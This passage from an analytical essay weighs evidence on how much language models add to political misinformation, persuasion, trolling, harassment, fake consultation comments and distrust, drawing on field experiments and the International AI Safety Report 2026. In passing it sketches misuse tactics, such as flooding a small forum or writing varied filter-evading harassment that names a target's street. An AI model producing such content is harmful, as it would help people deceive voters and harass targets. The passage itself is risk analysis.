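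The argument that supply doesn't limit the harm from false stories works well for national politics in a widely spoken language, but in small languages and local politics, supply may be the limit. Thousands of people will make up a story about a president, but a false story about a school board candidate has to come from someone who knows of the candidate and cares enough to write. A foreign operation may be unable to hire anyone who writes a small language well. People write almost no false stories in such places, so nearly all the harm from machine-written ones would be additional. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies and that the effect could be larger elsewhere. However, the evidence that false stories are scarce in small languages and local politics is also thin. The audiences are small too, so a propagandist would have to succeed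 in many towns to do as much harm as one popular national story.

A small group of very active users sees most misinformation, while most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and see very little of it. These active users tend to be strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, much like the Internet Research Agency's audience on Twitter. Showing them more text changes few minds because they already agree with it.

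But committed readers can spread a message even if it doesn't change their own views. By election day in 2016, retweets from ordinary accounts made up 75% to 80% of the exposures to foreign operations that Eady and colleagues recorded. Sympathisers are also the most likely to sign a petition after talking to a chatbot. An operation could therefore do harm by getting its supporters to act, although this seems hard to do with adverts, given Acronym's 0.4 points.

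Simon and colleagues expect better writing to add little. Propagandists could already make their material look more professional and often don't, perhaps because a rough post seems more authentic. Reliable outlets can use AI too, and they have far more readers. By one estimate, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to gain more readers than reliable news does. If false stories are 1% of what people read, doubling their readership adds about as much reading as a 1% increase in everything else.

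That calculation treats all reading as interchangeable, but better football reports don't help someone who believes in a false cancer cure. Better writing also helps an operation more if its writing was very poor to begin with, as in the IRA's early English comments.

The field experiments most firmly support another part of the argument, that people are hard to persuade. Most of them tested letters, adverts and calls, whereas models persuade best in long conversations, which moved opinions on policy by 10 points or more in surveys. But Kalla and Broockman's canvassers also held conversations, in which they asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it. Close to a general election, this changed almost no votes. A model can supply many more facts than a canvasser, but voters will still see party labels on the ballot and may choose by those.

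Survey experiments on policy are probably a better guide to ballot measures, where human campaigns also had a clear effect. More than half of the ballot-measure estimates come from one study of letters to voters. On ten of its twelve measures, the letters moved votes by 1.6 to 2.8 points. Written text can evidently change votes on ballot measures if it reaches voters as reliably as mail does.

The experiments also can't rule out very small effects. Even with 2 million voters, Aggarwal and colleagues would probably have missed a 0.2-point change in average turnout. An effect too small to detect could still change who wins a close election. Florida decided the 2000 presidential election by 537 votes out of almost 6 million, or less than 0.01%.

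This argument gives more reason to worry about trolls than about what a model adds to them. Suppose trolls change 3,000 votes out of 6 million, or 0.05%, and a model makes their total effect 10% larger, as in the earlier example with ten times as many posts. The model changes another 300 votes. If all of them switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 600, just enough to reverse Florida's result. Very few statewide contests are that close, and propagandists can't know in advance which ones will be. But for a newcomer who could not have run a campaign without the model, all 3,000 votes would be additional.

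### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited systematic evidence that manipulation with AI is widespread in the real world, or effective compared with human-written content. This is close to the sceptics' view of the present, but the report leaves the future open. Investigations by AI companies found little sign that people shared the content widely, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. The report suggests that persuasion may be harder outside the laboratory because reaching people often costs more than producing the content, and because people have more to lose from being wrong and hear competing views.

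The 1% is weak evidence about text, because a post counts only if someone recognises it as machine-written. In one study that the report cites, people took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after chatting with it for five minutes. The 1% also doesn't show how many people read the flagged items.

According to the report, AI has nevertheless likely helped keep influence operations at their current high level, since several sources describe operators using it to expand their work. This claim is about how much operators produce, so it is compatible with the finding that little effect has been proven. The risk could rise sharply as developers train more persuasive models and users come to depend on them, or it could level off. Researchers also don't know whether models are as good at spreading false beliefs as true ones. Many persuasion experiments can't answer this because they had models argue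 for a policy, which is neither true nor false.

### Harms that don't depend on persuasion

Distraction works by filling people's feeds, so it depends on volume. People already write many such posts where a state can order its own staff to do so, as China does. Filling an ordinary timeline would take a very large number of posts. In the last month of the 2016 campaign, the IRA would have needed about 35 times as many to match politicians and national news media in the average respondent's timeline. A single hashtag or a town's forum is much easier to flood, and a model could let one person do it. King and colleagues estimated how many posts Chinese officials wrote, but not how many people missed a story because of them.

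Harassment also depends on volume, but the messages all go to one person. Angry crowds already send that many without pay. A single person can paste the same insult a thousand times, but the target can filter out a repeated insult fairly easily. A thousand different messages that mention the target's street or employer are harder to filter and look as if they come from a crowd. A model can write these, so it adds most for a lone harasser or a small group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people using fake content to drive others out of politics and journalism, but most of its figures concern sexual images, and it finds no comprehensive data on how common or severe such attacks are. Reported incidents involving AI-generated content have increased since 2021, but that count combines text with pictures and video and depends on what people report.

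In public consultations, a higher volume of comments alone adds little, as the net neutrality comments showed. Variety could add more, because officials can group identical comments and read one of them, but reading 10,000 different comments at three minutes each takes 500 hours. Better writing might also have more influence. The International AI Safety Report cites an estimate that AI-written complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than human-written ones. Those were consumer complaints, not fake comments on a law, but they suggest that organisations respond to how well a letter is written. The test with comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme did not show whether machine-written comments can change a decision.

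One of the main issues facing the media, according to Şimşek's (2026) background paper on AI and reliable information, is that fabricating a claim costs less than verifying it. A model can invent a claim in a second that may take a journalist all day to disprove. But people can invent claims almost as quickly, and nobody needs to check a claim that has no readers. The workload for fact-checkers therefore depends on how many different false claims reach an audience, which may grow much more slowly than the number of posts. Simon and colleagues noted in 2023 that fact-checkers had more trouble with crude edits and real pictures taken out of context than with sophisticated fakes.

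A larger volume of posts affects moderators more than readers, because moderators have to deal even with posts that few people have read. Rewording the same message can multiply the decisions they have to make, unless their software detects that the posts mean the same thing. The amount of added work is unknown because platforms usually publish how many accounts or posts they removed, but not how many hours it took.

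This kind of overload would also weaken the sceptics' argument. Simon and colleagues say that misinformation is rare in wealthy democracies thanks to journalists, fact-checkers and other experts. If those people could no longer keep up, the audience for false news might grow.

Distrust can spread without much propaganda. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. The belief that Russia had swung the 2016 election made people doubt the electoral system, and may have made some readier to accept claims of fraud in 2020. Human trolls were enough to cause this, so the baseline for distrust is already high. Fear of language models could add to that distrust even where nobody has used one. Simon and colleagues point out that excessive warnings about AI can also reduce trust in accurate news.

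Public figures can also exploit that fear by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. Simon and colleagues find limited evidence that it works for politicians and argue that it doesn't need new technology. During the 2016 campaign, for example, a recording of Donald Trump from *Access Hollywood* was released, and he later questioned whether it was authentic. Whether such a denial works probably depends more on whether people already trust the speaker than on how good the available fakes are.

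Disbelief of true reports could do more damage than belief in false ones, because most reports are true. As an invented example, suppose someone reads 95 true reports and 5 false ones, and worry about fakes makes them 5 percentage points less likely to believe each report. On average, they would reject 4.75 more true reports and 0.25 more false ones. Neither study of the IRA's audience measured general trust, so they can't show how large this effect was for human trolls, let alone how much models have added to it.
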